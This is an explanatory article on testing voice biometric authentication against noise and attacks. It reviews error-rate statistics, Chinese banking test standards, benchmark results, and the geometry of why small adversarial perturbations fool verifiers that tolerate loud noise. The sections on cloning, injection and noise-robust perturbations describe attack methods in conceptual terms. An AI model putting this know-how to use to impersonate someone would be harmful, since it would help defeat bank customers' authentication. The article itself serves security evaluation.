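# Robustness testing of voice biometric authentication against adversarial audio

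## How voice authentication works and how it is tested

Voice authentication uses a person's speech to confirm their identity. Banks and call centres use it to let customers into their accounts, and phones, smart-home devices and some access-control systems use it in place of a password or a key. The user claims to be someone and speaks, and software compares the speech with a voice model it stored earlier for that person to decide whether the claim is true. Engineers call this speaker verification.

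Real users speak from streets, cars and kitchens, so testers often mix noise into speech at a few fixed levels and count the errors at each. They state the level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the added noise, in decibels (dB). A lower SNR means more noise. If a system keeps its errors within limits at, for example, 20, 10 and 0 dB, that is evidence that it will work for customers in noisy places such as cafés. An attacker may know those three levels and can shape audio to suit them. Whether the results are also evidence of resistance to attack depends on what the system computes and on whom the testers counted as an impostor.

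### From speech to a decision

Before any customer enrols, a developer trains a neural network on recordings of many speakers to turn an utterance into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Two recordings should produce similar embeddings if they come from the same person and dissimilar ones if they don't. At enrolment, the customer records one or more samples, and the system stores the resulting embedding as a reference. At each later login, it computes a new embedding and compares it with the reference (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*).

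Systems usually compare the two lists of numbers by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The system accepts the claim if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise rejects it. Text-dependent systems also check that the speaker says the right phrase, while text-independent systems work with any speech.

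The international standard for performance tests, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), lists further steps around this core. A quality check can send the user back for another sample. The decision policy can allow several attempts, which also gives an impostor several attempts.

The verifier's score measures how closely a voice matches the enrolled one, so a good copy can also score high. A second detector, called a countermeasure, therefore judges whether the speech is live and human or spoofed. According to *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026), most current systems that account for spoofing combine a verifier with a countermeasure, either by running them in sequence or by merging their scores. In the simplest arrangement, the system rejects the user if either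 the verifier or the countermeasure does.

### Counting mistakes

The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users the system turns away, and the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostors it lets in. Both depend on the threshold. Take an invented test with 1,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 attempts by impostors:

| Threshold | Genuine users refused | Impostors accepted | FRR | FAR |
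|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 60 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 90 | 1 | 9% | 0.1% |

The middle row gives the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) are equal. Here it is 2%. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system in one number, but a bank has little reason to operate at that threshold. ISO/IEC 19795-1 deprecates the EER as a summary figure and requires FAR and FRR to be reported together across the range of thresholds tested.

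In an ordinary performance test, the "impostors" are people who speak in their normal voices while the software compares their speech with someone else's reference. Testers call them zero-effort impostors because they make no attempt at impersonation. The standard's scope explicitly excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system.

A verifier with a very low false acceptance rate (FAR) can still accept many cloned voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a verifier's threshold for a FAR of 0.01%, which means it accepts one in 10,000 impostors who make no attempt to imitate the target. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools, using 20 minutes of genuine speech per person. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the samples from one tool, 56.2%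 from the second and 82.7% from the third. These rates are several thousand times the FAR, even though the team added no noise to the samples. The verifier was a research model that the team trained and tested without a countermeasure, so the percentages do not carry over to any particular bank.

Testing a system that has a countermeasure adds a third kind of trial, the spoof, which has its own error rate. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports separate EERs for telling users from other people and for telling users from spoofs on ASVspoof 5, a public collection of genuine and attacked speech. When the verifier and countermeasure were trained separately and their scores merged, the EERs were 4.2% for other people and 11.9% for spoofs. A jointly trained version had EERs of 8.0% and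 7.6%, so it was better at detecting spoofs but worse at rejecting other people, partly because the training objective put more weight on spoofs.

Noise can also affect the verifier and the spoof detector differently. Hong and colleagues' spoof detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clean audio and 16.24% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Testing only the verifier at 10 dB would not have shown this increase. Training the detector on artificially degraded speech reduced its error rate on the noisy audio to 2.55%.

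### Attacks and the routes they take

A spoofing attack is an attempt to pass as someone else. The crudest version is replay, in which the attacker plays a recording of the real user. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented replay attack on a voice system to the 1990s. Speech synthesis generates new sentences in the target's voice from text, and voice conversion turns one person's speech into another's. Both have become easy to do. One tool that Hong and colleagues list needs between half a minute and two minutes of the target's speech and about ten minutes of training. Mimicry needs no software. An impressionist can try it, and researchers have shown that speaking through a PVC pipe can fool some voice recognition systems.

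Unlike attacks that copy a person's voice, an adversarial perturbation exploits the model. It is a small change to audio, computed to make a particular kind of model give the answer the attacker wants. In principle, the attacker uses the target model or a stand-in to work out how small changes to the waveform affect the similarity score, then keeps the changes that raise the score while limiting their size. The resulting audio need not sound like the target speaker to a human listener.

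Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System* that studies of text-independent systems usually give the attacker the victim's enrolment recording. Much of this research is therefore open to the fair objection that an attacker with that recording could just play it, without computing an adversarial attack. The objection is weaker if the system can detect replayed recordings. It also does not apply to text-dependent systems, where an attacker may have plenty of the victim's ordinary speech but no recording of the passphrase.

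Attackers can also combine methods, such as by cloning a voice to pass the verifier and then perturbing the clone to get it past the countermeasure.

How audio enters the system matters as much as what it contains. In a presentation attack, which is over-the-air, the sound reaches the system's own microphone, for example from a loudspeaker. Laboratories test defences against presentation attacks under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. In an injection attack, the audio bypasses the microphone and enters through a file upload, a software interface or a compromised connection.

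Telephone calls don't fit clearly into either category. The bank doesn't control the microphone, because callers use their own phones. An attacker can hold a loudspeaker to the phone or feed a file directly into an internet call, and in both cases the bank receives only what the call transmits.

The noise added in tests represents the background noise around an honest user. An attacker on the phone can call from a quiet room, and one who injects an audio file avoids background noise entirely. Attackers have to deal with noise only when the microphone is fixed in a noisy place, such as a door panel on a busy street, and even then they can return at night when the street is quieter.

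### What a decibel figure measures

For speech x and added sound δ, the usual definition is

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm: square every sample of the waveform, add up the squares and take the square root. Every 20 dB is a factor of 10 in amplitude and a factor of 100 in power. The descriptions in the last column are rough, since much depends on the kind of noise.

| SNR | Speech amplitude relative to noise | Speech power relative to noise | Roughly what a listener hears |
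|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 10 times | 100 times | Clear speech with a faint hiss or hum behind it |
| 10 dB | 3.2 times | 10 times | Obvious background noise, speech still easy to follow |
| 0 dB | equal | equal | Noise as strong as the voice, so following it takes effort |

The SNR formula doesn't account for the type of sound added, so a fan, a crowd and a computed perturbation all get the same SNR if their norms are the same. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses this property to compare the effects of harmless noise and adversarial perturbations at the same target SNR. This is a sensible control for research, but for certification, "10 dB" alone is an incomplete description of a test condition.

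A noise label such as "15 dB" can be incomplete even without an attacker. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) use a typical recent test format, with noise at 5, 15 and 25 dB and cosine scoring. They warn that their test software substitutes plain random noise when it cannot find the recorded noise files, and that they have not verified parts of the record of test conditions. Two results marked "15 dB" could therefore come from tests with quite different kinds of noise.

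An adversarial perturbation can also be much quieter than the noise in these tests. Sankala and colleagues attacked a text-dependent system by adding perturbations to recordings of the real user saying the wrong passphrase. The system accepted 64.28% of the comparisons at an average SNR of 30.3 dB, where the perturbation has about a tenth of the power that noise would have in a 20 dB test of the same speech. When the recordings were of a different person saying the wrong passphrase, the system accepted 42.12% of the comparisons, at 32.4 dB.

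The attack used full knowledge of the model and added the perturbation digitally rather than through a loudspeaker, so this is close to a best case for the attacker. The result also doesn't show whether such a perturbation would still work under added noise. But it does show that a system that tolerates loud noise can still be fooled by a quieter sound.

### How many trials are enough

If a tester runs N trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. By the "rule of three", the rate is no higher than about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

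If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For large N, this is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N.

When a test produces no false matches, dividing 3 by the number of independent comparisons gives an approximate upper limit on the false match rate at 95% confidence. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, Iyer (2015) shows that a thousand comparisons without a false match support a rate of at most 0.3%. With ten comparisons, the shortcut gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The shortcut is good enough from about 30 comparisons upwards. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 6.9.

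Demonstrating a low error rate therefore takes many trials. Supporting a FAR of 0.01% takes 30,000 impostor trials without a false acceptance. For the trials to be strictly independent, each must use a new pair of people, which requires 60,000 people. In practice, testers compare everyone with everyone else and accept some loss of confidence.

Repeated trials from one person weaken the rule because they are not independent. ISO/IEC 19795-1 notes that ten attempts from each of 100 people are not statistically equivalent to one attempt from each of 1,000. In the extreme case, where each person either always fools the system or never does, nine of each person's ten attempts add nothing, so the tester has only 100 trials and the ceiling is 3%, not 0.3%. Real voices fall between this extreme and full independence. The standard cites research that divides people into "goats", whom systems often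 fail to recognise, "lambs", whose references are easy to match, and "wolves", who are unusually good at matching others. If the test group includes no wolves, the system will look very safe no matter how many times each person is tested.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to attack tests. A thousand files from one cloning tool may amount to little more than one trial of that tool. The ceiling also applies only to the population the trials came from, whereas an attacker uses whatever works. The spoof detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an EER of 0.83% on clones from the same tools that supplied its training data, but 24.84% on speech from eight other synthesis systems. The second test had only 326 utterances, but sampling error does not explain a thirtyfold difference.

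### Measuring, passing and conforming

A measurement method specifies how to get a number. For example, a tester might add recorded street noise at 10 dB, run a set number of trials with a set number of people, and count the false accepts. A pass threshold is the value that number has to meet, such as a FAR of at most 0.1%. A conformity requirement is a rule that a product must be shown to meet some condition before anyone may sell it, certify it or use it for a given purpose.

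A test conforms to ISO/IEC 19795-1 if the testers plan, run and report it as the document requires. The standards distinguish this from how well the product performs, but people often confuse the two. A voice product with a very high FAR can go through a conforming test, because the pass mark comes from outside the standard. For example, iBeta, an accredited American test laboratory, follows a fixed ISO procedure from the same series but agrees on the target FAR and FRR with the client before the test begins.

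The requirements in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security evaluation of biometrics* (2009) are independent of any certification scheme, and whoever runs a scheme has to adapt and incorporate them. If a regulator wrote only "must pass at 20, 10 and 0 dB" into a rule, someone would still have to decide which noise to use, how many people to test, what error rate counts as a pass, and whether any of the impostors should actively try to fool the system.

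## Noise tests in written standards and in research

In June 2021, the Payment & Clearing Association of China (PCAC), an industry body, published a detailed procedure for testing voice authentication in noise. The standard, *Testing specifications for voiceprint recognition based on security application for mobile finance* (T/PCAC 0010-2021), is for banking and payment apps that check a customer's voice. It also covers attacks, so it comes close to what a regulator might write if noise results had to count towards approval.

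### China's test for banking apps

In the apps PCAC has in mind, the server generates a string of digits, normally six or eight, and the customer has at most 120 seconds to read it aloud. An old recording of the customer is unlikely to pass because the system checks the digits as well as the voice. The scope excludes telephone and internet calls, and therefore bank call centres.

Testing starts in a quiet room with at least 500 people, who each make ten recordings for enrolment and ten for login. The laboratory sets the threshold to keep the FAR at or below 0.5%. The FRR at that threshold must be no more than 3.0%. Because the threshold is chosen to meet the FAR limit, a product can fail only on its FRR.

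The noise tests use the same threshold. At least 50 people enrol in quiet, then read digits in ambient noise of 40–50 dB and 51–60 dB, ten times at each level. PCAC asks for a range of noise sources, including traffic, machinery, building sites, public places and household appliances. Both noise levels are fairly mild. A quiet library is around 40 dB and ordinary conversation around 60 dB, while a busy street is often above 70 dB.

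Reusing the threshold is a good choice because noise shifts the verifier's scores, and a laboratory that chose a new threshold for each noise level would hide some of the loss in accuracy. PCAC also requires the laboratory to shuffle the recordings from all the tests into one random sequence, and the vendor may not adjust the system until the end, so nobody can switch on a special setting for the noisy recordings.

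| Test | Recording conditions | Minimum number of people | FAR limit | FRR limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic accuracy | Quiet | 500 | 0.5% | 3.0% | Required |
| Noise, 40–50 dB | Noisy | 50 | 0.5% | 3.0% | Suggested |
| Noise, 51–60 dB | Noisy | 50 | 0.5% | 3.3% | Suggested |
| Voice change after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months | Quiet | 50 | 0.5% | 5.0% | Suggested |
| Each of four kinds of attack | Quiet | 20 | 0.5% | 3.0% | Suggested |

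Only the limits in the first row are binding. To pass the noise test, a system must have "the ability" to verify voices in different noise environments, and PCAC adds that lower error rates indicate a stronger ability. The numbers for noise are in an annex of "suggested reference ranges". A laboratory could fail a product that refused 10% of its users at 55 dB, but the text does not require it to. The attack tests also have no binding number, since the system must "withstand" each kind of attack but the 0.5% is only a suggestion.

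The suggested limits for the two noise bands are also closer together than the test can measure. With 50 people and ten recordings each, the laboratory has 500 genuine attempts per band. A limit of 3.0% allows 15 refusals and a limit of 3.3% allows 16.

### Attacks tested only in quiet rooms

PCAC's four attack sets cover mimicry, synthetic or converted speech, replayed recordings, and spliced recordings. To get around a random code, a splicing attacker cuts up old recordings of the customer and reassembles them into the requested digits. The laboratory records all four sets in quiet rooms, so the tests include no attacks in noise.

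This choice can reasonably be defended, because most attackers can find a quiet room and background noise would usually make a copied voice less likely to pass the verifier. But noise can also hide traces that a countermeasure relies on. The spoof detector that Hong and colleagues tested made far more errors on noisy audio than on clean audio. A product with a detector like that could do well in PCAC's noise test and its attack tests, and still accept cloned speech played with some traffic noise behind it.

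PCAC does not explicitly include adversarial perturbations. One of its criteria mentions artificial speech made "by mechanical or electronic methods", which could be read broadly to include perturbed audio, but the recordings it prescribes for that criterion are all converted or synthetic speech. A laboratory could therefore follow the whole procedure without running an attack like the one by Sankala and colleagues.

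PCAC includes one check relevant to injection attacks, in which testers try to tamper with the voice data on the phone from other devices or programs. The app fails if they succeed.

The attack sets are also too small to support the suggested limit. Twenty people with ten attack recordings each give 200 attacks of each kind. If none succeeds, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is three times the limit of 0.5%. Supporting 0.5% would take about 600 independent attacks without a success. If one of the 200 attacks succeeds, the measured rate is exactly 0.5%, so the product stays within the limit even though the upper bound is about 2.35%.

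With only 20 people, the 200 attacks are unlikely to be independent. If each person's voice can either always or never be copied, there are effectively only 20 trials, and the upper bound is 14%.

PCAC also recommends that apps allow no more than five failures in a row. If each attempt has an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who gets five attempts would succeed about 7% of the time.

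One remedy is to apply the limit to the upper bound instead of the measured rate. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies passwordless login products, does this for false accepts and false rejects in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), using the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. An 80% interval is a looser standard than a 95% one, but 200 failed attacks would still leave an upper bound of at least 0.8%, so a test with PCAC's minimum sample could never meet a 0.5% limit under that rule.

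### Ambient decibels are not SNR

The decibel levels in PCAC describe how loud the room is, not the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). To get the SNR, a tester has to measure the speech level in the same place and subtract the noise level from it. For example, speech at 65 dB in 55 dB noise has an SNR of 10 dB.

PCAC doesn't fix the level of the speech. A person's voice might reach the microphone at 55 dB if they speak softly at arm's length, and at 75 dB if they hold the phone near their mouth.

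| Speech level at the microphone | SNR in 40 dB noise | SNR in 50 dB noise | SNR in 60 dB noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 dB | 15 dB | 5 dB | −5 dB |
| 65 dB | 25 dB | 15 dB | 5 dB |
| 75 dB | 35 dB | 25 dB | 15 dB |

Two laboratories could both follow PCAC's instructions at 60 dB and give the verifier audio whose SNR differs by 20 dB. PCAC also does not specify whether to weight the decibels for human hearing, which would give less weight to low-pitched noise such as lorry engines. Recording the type of noise and the speech and noise levels at the microphone would fix most of these problems with little extra work.

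The distinction also matters for attacks, because an attacker with a loudspeaker can turn up the volume. In a room with 55 dB of noise, a recording that reaches the microphone at 75 dB has an SNR of 20 dB, which is higher than many genuine users would achieve.

### When the system refuses noisy audio

PCAC requires systems to have a quality check, which can require a user to record again. The system must be able to assess a recording's SNR, how much of it is distorted from being too loud, and whether it is complete. But PCAC sets no minimum SNR and no rule for how the laboratory should count recordings that the system rejects.

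That omission can decide the result. Suppose 500 genuine users try to log in at 55 dB, the quality check refuses 100 of them, and the verifier wrongly rejects 12 of the other 400. If the laboratory omits the refused recordings, the FRR is 12/400, or 3.0%, and the product is within PCAC's suggested limit. If it counts them as rejections, the FRR is 112/500, or 22.4%, which better describes what happened to the users.

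Under FIDO Alliance rules, the laboratory counts a false rejection if the system never gets a usable sample from a genuine user. It computes the false acceptance rate (FAR) afterwards from stored samples that the system accepted for comparison, which excludes refused samples. In attack tests, a refusal counts as a failed attack, because some systems respond to a suspected spoof by refusing the sample.

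These rules make sense for the attacks in the test, but they can make a system look more secure than it is when the attacks are noisy. Suppose a laboratory plays 200 cloned recordings in loud noise. The quality check rejects 160, and the system accepts ten of the remaining 40. The attack success rate is 5% of all attempts but 25% of those that reached the verifier. An attacker who knows about the check will send clean audio, and will probably succeed at a rate closer to 25%.

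In an extreme case, the test measures only the quality check. If a system refuses all audio below 15 dB, recordings at 10 dB and 0 dB never reach the verifier. The system can report no false accepts at 0 dB because it accepts nobody at that level. A useful report would give the share of recordings refused for quality, rejected by the verifier, and accepted at each noise level.

### Other Chinese standards

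PCAC drew its tests from the requirements of JR/T 0164-2018, a standard the People's Bank of China issued in October 2018. According to China Banking News, the standard was the central bank's first on biometrics specifically for the financial sector, and followed three years of work by China Construction Bank, Tsinghua University and d-Ear Technologies, a Beijing company.

An older police standard for voiceprint verification algorithms, the Ministry of Public Security's GA/T 1179-2014, sets accuracy requirements that vary with the recording channel, meaning the microphone and the line, but include no noise level. It fixes the FRR and limits the FAR, the reverse of PCAC's approach. When enrolment and login use the same channel, the FRR is 2.0% and the FAR may be up to 2.0% at the first level or 1.0% at the second. When the channels differ, the FRR is 5.0% and the FAR may be up to 8.0% at the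 first level or 4.0% at the second.

The national standard for voice recognition on mobile devices is GB/T 37036.5-2023, part of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information technology* (2023) series. It has separate clauses on noise immunity and sample quality, and its performance clauses cover the same seven topics as PCAC's. The overlap is unsurprising, since Tsinghua and d-Ear helped draft both documents.

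No voice standard found so far requires systems to pass a test at a stated SNR for approval, though one may exist among the many national and industry documents. PCAC comes closest with its two ambient noise bands, but the error limits for those bands are only suggestions.

Companies already present noise resistance as part of official certification. Shine's *Chongqing company reaches a milestone in consumer finance* reports that a Chinese state research academy certified a voice system built by the lender Mashang Consumer Finance. The system checks both who is speaking and whether the speech is live. Company officials said it also earned high marks for noise resistance. A customer could easily take that as a claim about security.

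### SVeritas: noise and attacks in one benchmark

Researchers do use fixed SNR levels. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests speaker verification models under noise, echo, phone compression, ageing, synthetic speech and adversarial attacks. It offers a rare chance to check whether the models that do best in noise also do best under attack.

For the noise tests, the team took recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and digitally mixed in noise at 5, 15 and 25 dB. They used Gaussian noise (a steady hiss), environmental noise, and crosstalk from other speakers. The table gives the EER of each of the six models without added echo, where random guessing would score 50%.

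| Noise | SNR | WavLM-Base | WavLM-Base+ | RedimNet | ECAPA-TDNN | MFA-Conformer | TitaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.1% | 20.2% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Hiss | 25 dB | 30.1% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Hiss | 15 dB | 32.0% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 11.9% |
| Hiss | 5 dB | 31.9% | 34.5% | 21.8% | 19.0% | 31.5% | 17.4% |
| Environmental | 25 dB | 27.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
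| Environmental | 15 dB | 34.8% | 32.3% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 11.2% |
| Environmental | 5 dB | 42.0% | 43.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 26.7% | 23.6% |
| Crosstalk | 25 dB | 35.4% | 29.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| Crosstalk | 15 dB | 43.4% | 41.6% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 22.7% |
| Crosstalk | 5 dB | 47.5% | 47.4% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |

The type of noise matters about as much as the level. At 15 dB, ECAPA-TDNN's error rate is 12.7% in hiss and 26.0% in crosstalk. Its error rate is higher in crosstalk at 25 dB than in hiss at 15 dB, although the crosstalk has only a tenth of the power. The ranking of the models also changes with the type of noise. At 15 dB, RedimNet does better than ECAPA-TDNN in environmental noise but worse in hiss. If a rule specified only the level, such as 15 dB, a vendor could choose the type of noise that suits its product.

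These error rates are not directly comparable with PCAC's limits, because the EER threshold changes with the noise condition. At a fixed threshold, noise could cause mainly false rejects, mainly false accepts, or a mixture, and the EER doesn't show which.

Computer mixing also leaves out Lombard speech, the louder and differently articulated speech people produce in noise. Baali and colleagues tested its effect separately with 54 speakers. For women, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of about 1% when both recordings were ordinary speech or both were Lombard speech, but 2.5% when the same-speaker pairs had one of each. A customer who enrols at home and logs in from a train creates that mixed condition. PCAC's test captures the effect because its speakers enrol in quiet and then talk in real noise.

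The team also tested five of the models, excluding TitaNet, against two known adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs full access to the model, while FakeBob only needs to submit audio and observe the system's responses. The next table compares the results with those from two of the noise conditions.

| Model | Hiss, 15 dB | Environmental, 15 dB | FGSM | FakeBob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
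| ECAPA-TDNN | 12.7% | 13.6% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| RedimNet | 16.0% | 10.5% | 37.6% | 10.8% |
| MFA-Conformer | 18.9% | 15.3% | 45.3% | 35.5% |
| WavLM-Base+ | 31.7% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| WavLM-Base | 32.0% | 34.8% | 48.4% | 25.8% |

ECAPA-TDNN is the best of the five in hiss, at all three levels, and the worst under both attacks. Its 62.4% under FakeBob is worse than guessing, so it tended to score the attacked pairs higher than the clean ones. WavLM-Base+ is poor in noise and comes second under FakeBob. RedimNet, on the other hand, does well in both. (The paper's text credits MFA-Conformer with the lowest error rates under both attacks, but its own results give that place to RedimNet.)

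The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Between FakeBob and noise at 15 dB, it is −0.3 for hiss and 0.1 for environmental noise. Five models are far too few to establish that there is no relationship, but a buyer choosing among these five by the hiss test would have picked the model that did worst in both attack tests.

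The attack results have a more serious weakness: they don't measure impersonation. Both recordings in every pair come from the same person, and the model is supposed to accept the pair if both are clean and reject it if one has been perturbed. This tests whether the model reacts to tampering, but a bank mostly wants to know whether a stranger can pass as a customer. A verifier that accepts a slightly altered recording of the right person is arguably working correctly.

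The attack tests also use a different speech collection from the noise tests. Baali and colleagues don't report how large the perturbations were, so readers can't tell whether a perturbation was louder or quieter than the noise at 25 dB. Like PCAC, they tested noise and attacks separately and did not add noise to the attacked audio.

### The case for fixed noise levels

A voice system that fails in a noisy café is a bad product, and testing at a few fixed noise levels is still a sensible way to detect that failure.

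Tests that mix recorded noise into speech are easy to repeat, because anyone with the same files and instructions can produce the same noisy audio. Dean, Kanagasundaram and colleagues, in *The QUT-NOISE-SRE Protocol for the Evaluation of Noisy Speaker Recognition*, recorded over ten hours of background noise at ten locations and designed a procedure for mixing it into speech collections that researchers already used. Two products can therefore be tested under identical conditions, even years apart. This is much harder with live recordings of the kind PCAC requires.

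Noise tests also take less work than attack tests. Once a laboratory has the speech and the noise, testing another noise level takes only computing time. An attack test needs people who understand the attacks, and it goes out of date as new cloning tools appear, whereas traffic will probably sound much the same in five years.

A test also needs only a few noise levels to be informative. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and noise type in the SVeritas results, the error rate falls at each step from 5 to 15 to 25 dB. The exception is WavLM-Base in hiss, where the rates at 5 and 15 dB are almost identical. If a system works at 5 dB and at 15 dB, it is reasonable to expect it to work at 10 dB in the same kind of noise. Baali and colleagues list their fixed levels as a limitation, since real distortions vary in strength and interact, but the limitation seems modest for ordinary noise.

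Good performance in noise may indirectly help security. If a bank's system keeps refusing customers who call from the street, the bank will be tempted to lower the threshold or send those customers to a fallback such as security questions. Either change could make an attack easier.

All of these arguments assume that the noise doesn't depend on the system being tested. This holds for a bus engine, but an attacker can search for the sound that the verifier handles worst. The FIDO Alliance recognises this difference and tests spoofing separately from false accepts.

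When a noise test's levels are public, a vendor can train a model on traffic noise at 5, 15 and 25 dB in order to pass. The product will then work better in traffic, as long as the test recordings stay out of the training data. But an attacker can use the same levels to design audio that still works when that much noise is added.

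## What the mathematics says about random and adversarial noise

Sankala and colleagues fooled a verifier with perturbations much quieter than the noise in a typical test. A system can tolerate a loud sound and fail on a quiet one for a fairly simple geometric reason. Random noise changes every sample of a recording without coordination, so most of its effects on the score cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

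### A linear score

A digital recording with d samples is a point in a space of d dimensions. Suppose a verifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the samples, w·x, and accepts the recording if the score exceeds a threshold. A flat boundary then separates accepted recordings from rejected ones. Real verifiers are more complicated, but a smooth score is roughly linear for small enough changes to the recording.

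Adding a sound δ changes this score by w·δ. For a given norm ‖δ‖, the largest change is ‖w‖·‖δ‖, which happens when δ points in the same direction as w. White noise, a steady hiss, spreads its squared norm evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions, and only one of them affects the score. The typical change is therefore ‖w‖·‖δ‖/√d.

Three seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second gives d = 48,000, and √d is about 219. A perfectly aimed perturbation moves the score as far as white noise with 219 times its amplitude, a difference of 46.8 dB.

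### Three seconds of speech in noise

Suppose a verifier correctly rejects a stranger's three-second recording but wrongly accepts 1% of its noisy copies, each made by adding fresh white noise at an SNR of 10 dB. If the score is linear, the component of the noise towards the decision boundary follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the same as the noise in each audio sample. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary is 2.33σ from the original recording.

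The whole noise signal has a norm of about 219σ. At 10 dB the speech has 3.16 times that norm, or 693σ. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has an SNR of

20 · log₁₀(693 / 2.33) ≈ 49.5 dB

Its amplitude is about 1/300 of the speech and 1/94 of the noise that the verifier resisted 99% of the time.

Lower error rates help surprisingly little. The last column gives the number of error-free trials needed to support each rate, calculated with the rule of three.

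| Share of noisy copies accepted at 10 dB | Distance to the boundary | SNR of the smallest successful perturbation | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 54.7 dB | 30 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 49.5 dB | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 47.0 dB | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 45.4 dB | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75σ | 43.3 dB | 3 million |
| about 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 21.9σ | 30.0 dB | about 10¹⁰⁶ |

To force the attacker up to 30 dB, where the perturbation would still be faint, a system would need an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶. No test could measure a rate that low, because it would take far more trials than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

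Measured attacks fall on both sides of the 49.5 dB estimate. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) describes an attack that made a model misidentify 99.2% of test recordings, using perturbations at SNRs of up to 57.2 dB. That attack only had to cause some wrong answer, which is easier than passing as a chosen customer. Sankala and colleagues' attack had to pass as the customer saying the right phrase, and its perturbations had an average SNR of 30.3 dB.

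### An attack that allows for the noise

If the test adds noise after the attacker has prepared the audio, a perturbation that just reaches the boundary will work about half the time, since the noise is equally likely to push the score either way. To succeed 99% of the time in the same 10 dB noise, the attacker has to move the score another 2.33σ past the boundary, for a total of 4.65σ, or 43.5 dB. This doubles the perturbation's amplitude, which is still only 1/47 of the noise's.

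The same calculation applies to a test at several noise levels. Suppose a verifier accepts only 1% of noisy copies of the stranger's recording at 0 dB, the loudest of three levels, and even fewer at 10 and 20 dB. An attacker who prepares for 0 dB needs a perturbation with an SNR of about 33.5 dB, which works 99% of the time at 0 dB and almost always at the other two levels, where there is less noise to disturb it. An attacker who reads the published levels can work out how much margin to add, and adding quieter levels to the test doesn't change that margin.

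This ideal case assumes that the attacker knows w exactly and that the perturbation reaches the verifier unaltered. Only experiments can show how close an attacker comes to the ideal with a real verifier, a loudspeaker and a room.

### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the √d rule still holds, up to constant factors, for a neural network's curved boundary if it bends gently enough. They measure bending by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at any point without crossing it. For purely random noise, the proof requires this radius to be at least 5d times the distance from the recording to the boundary, which is 240,000 times in the three-second example. This condition is very strict, but the rule can hold without it.

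Their experiments suggest that it often holds, at least approximately. They restricted an attacker to m randomly chosen directions out of d. In theory, the smallest successful perturbation is then √(d/m) times larger than with all d directions available. Across four combinations of image network and data set, the average came within 10% of this prediction, even when m was only 1% of d.

This also matters for attackers who control only part of the signal. In the three-second example, an attacker limited to 1% of the directions (480) would need a perturbation ten times larger. At 29.5 dB, it would still be far quieter than the noise in the test.

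Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, ask how likely a random test is to find a nearby boundary. For a flat boundary at distance ε and random perturbations drawn from a ball of radius r, they prove that the chance per perturbation is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2)

With d = 48,000 and random perturbations up to ten times larger than the smallest successful attack, this is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁵. That agrees well with the last row of the table, where the noise also has ten times the amplitude of the perturbation.

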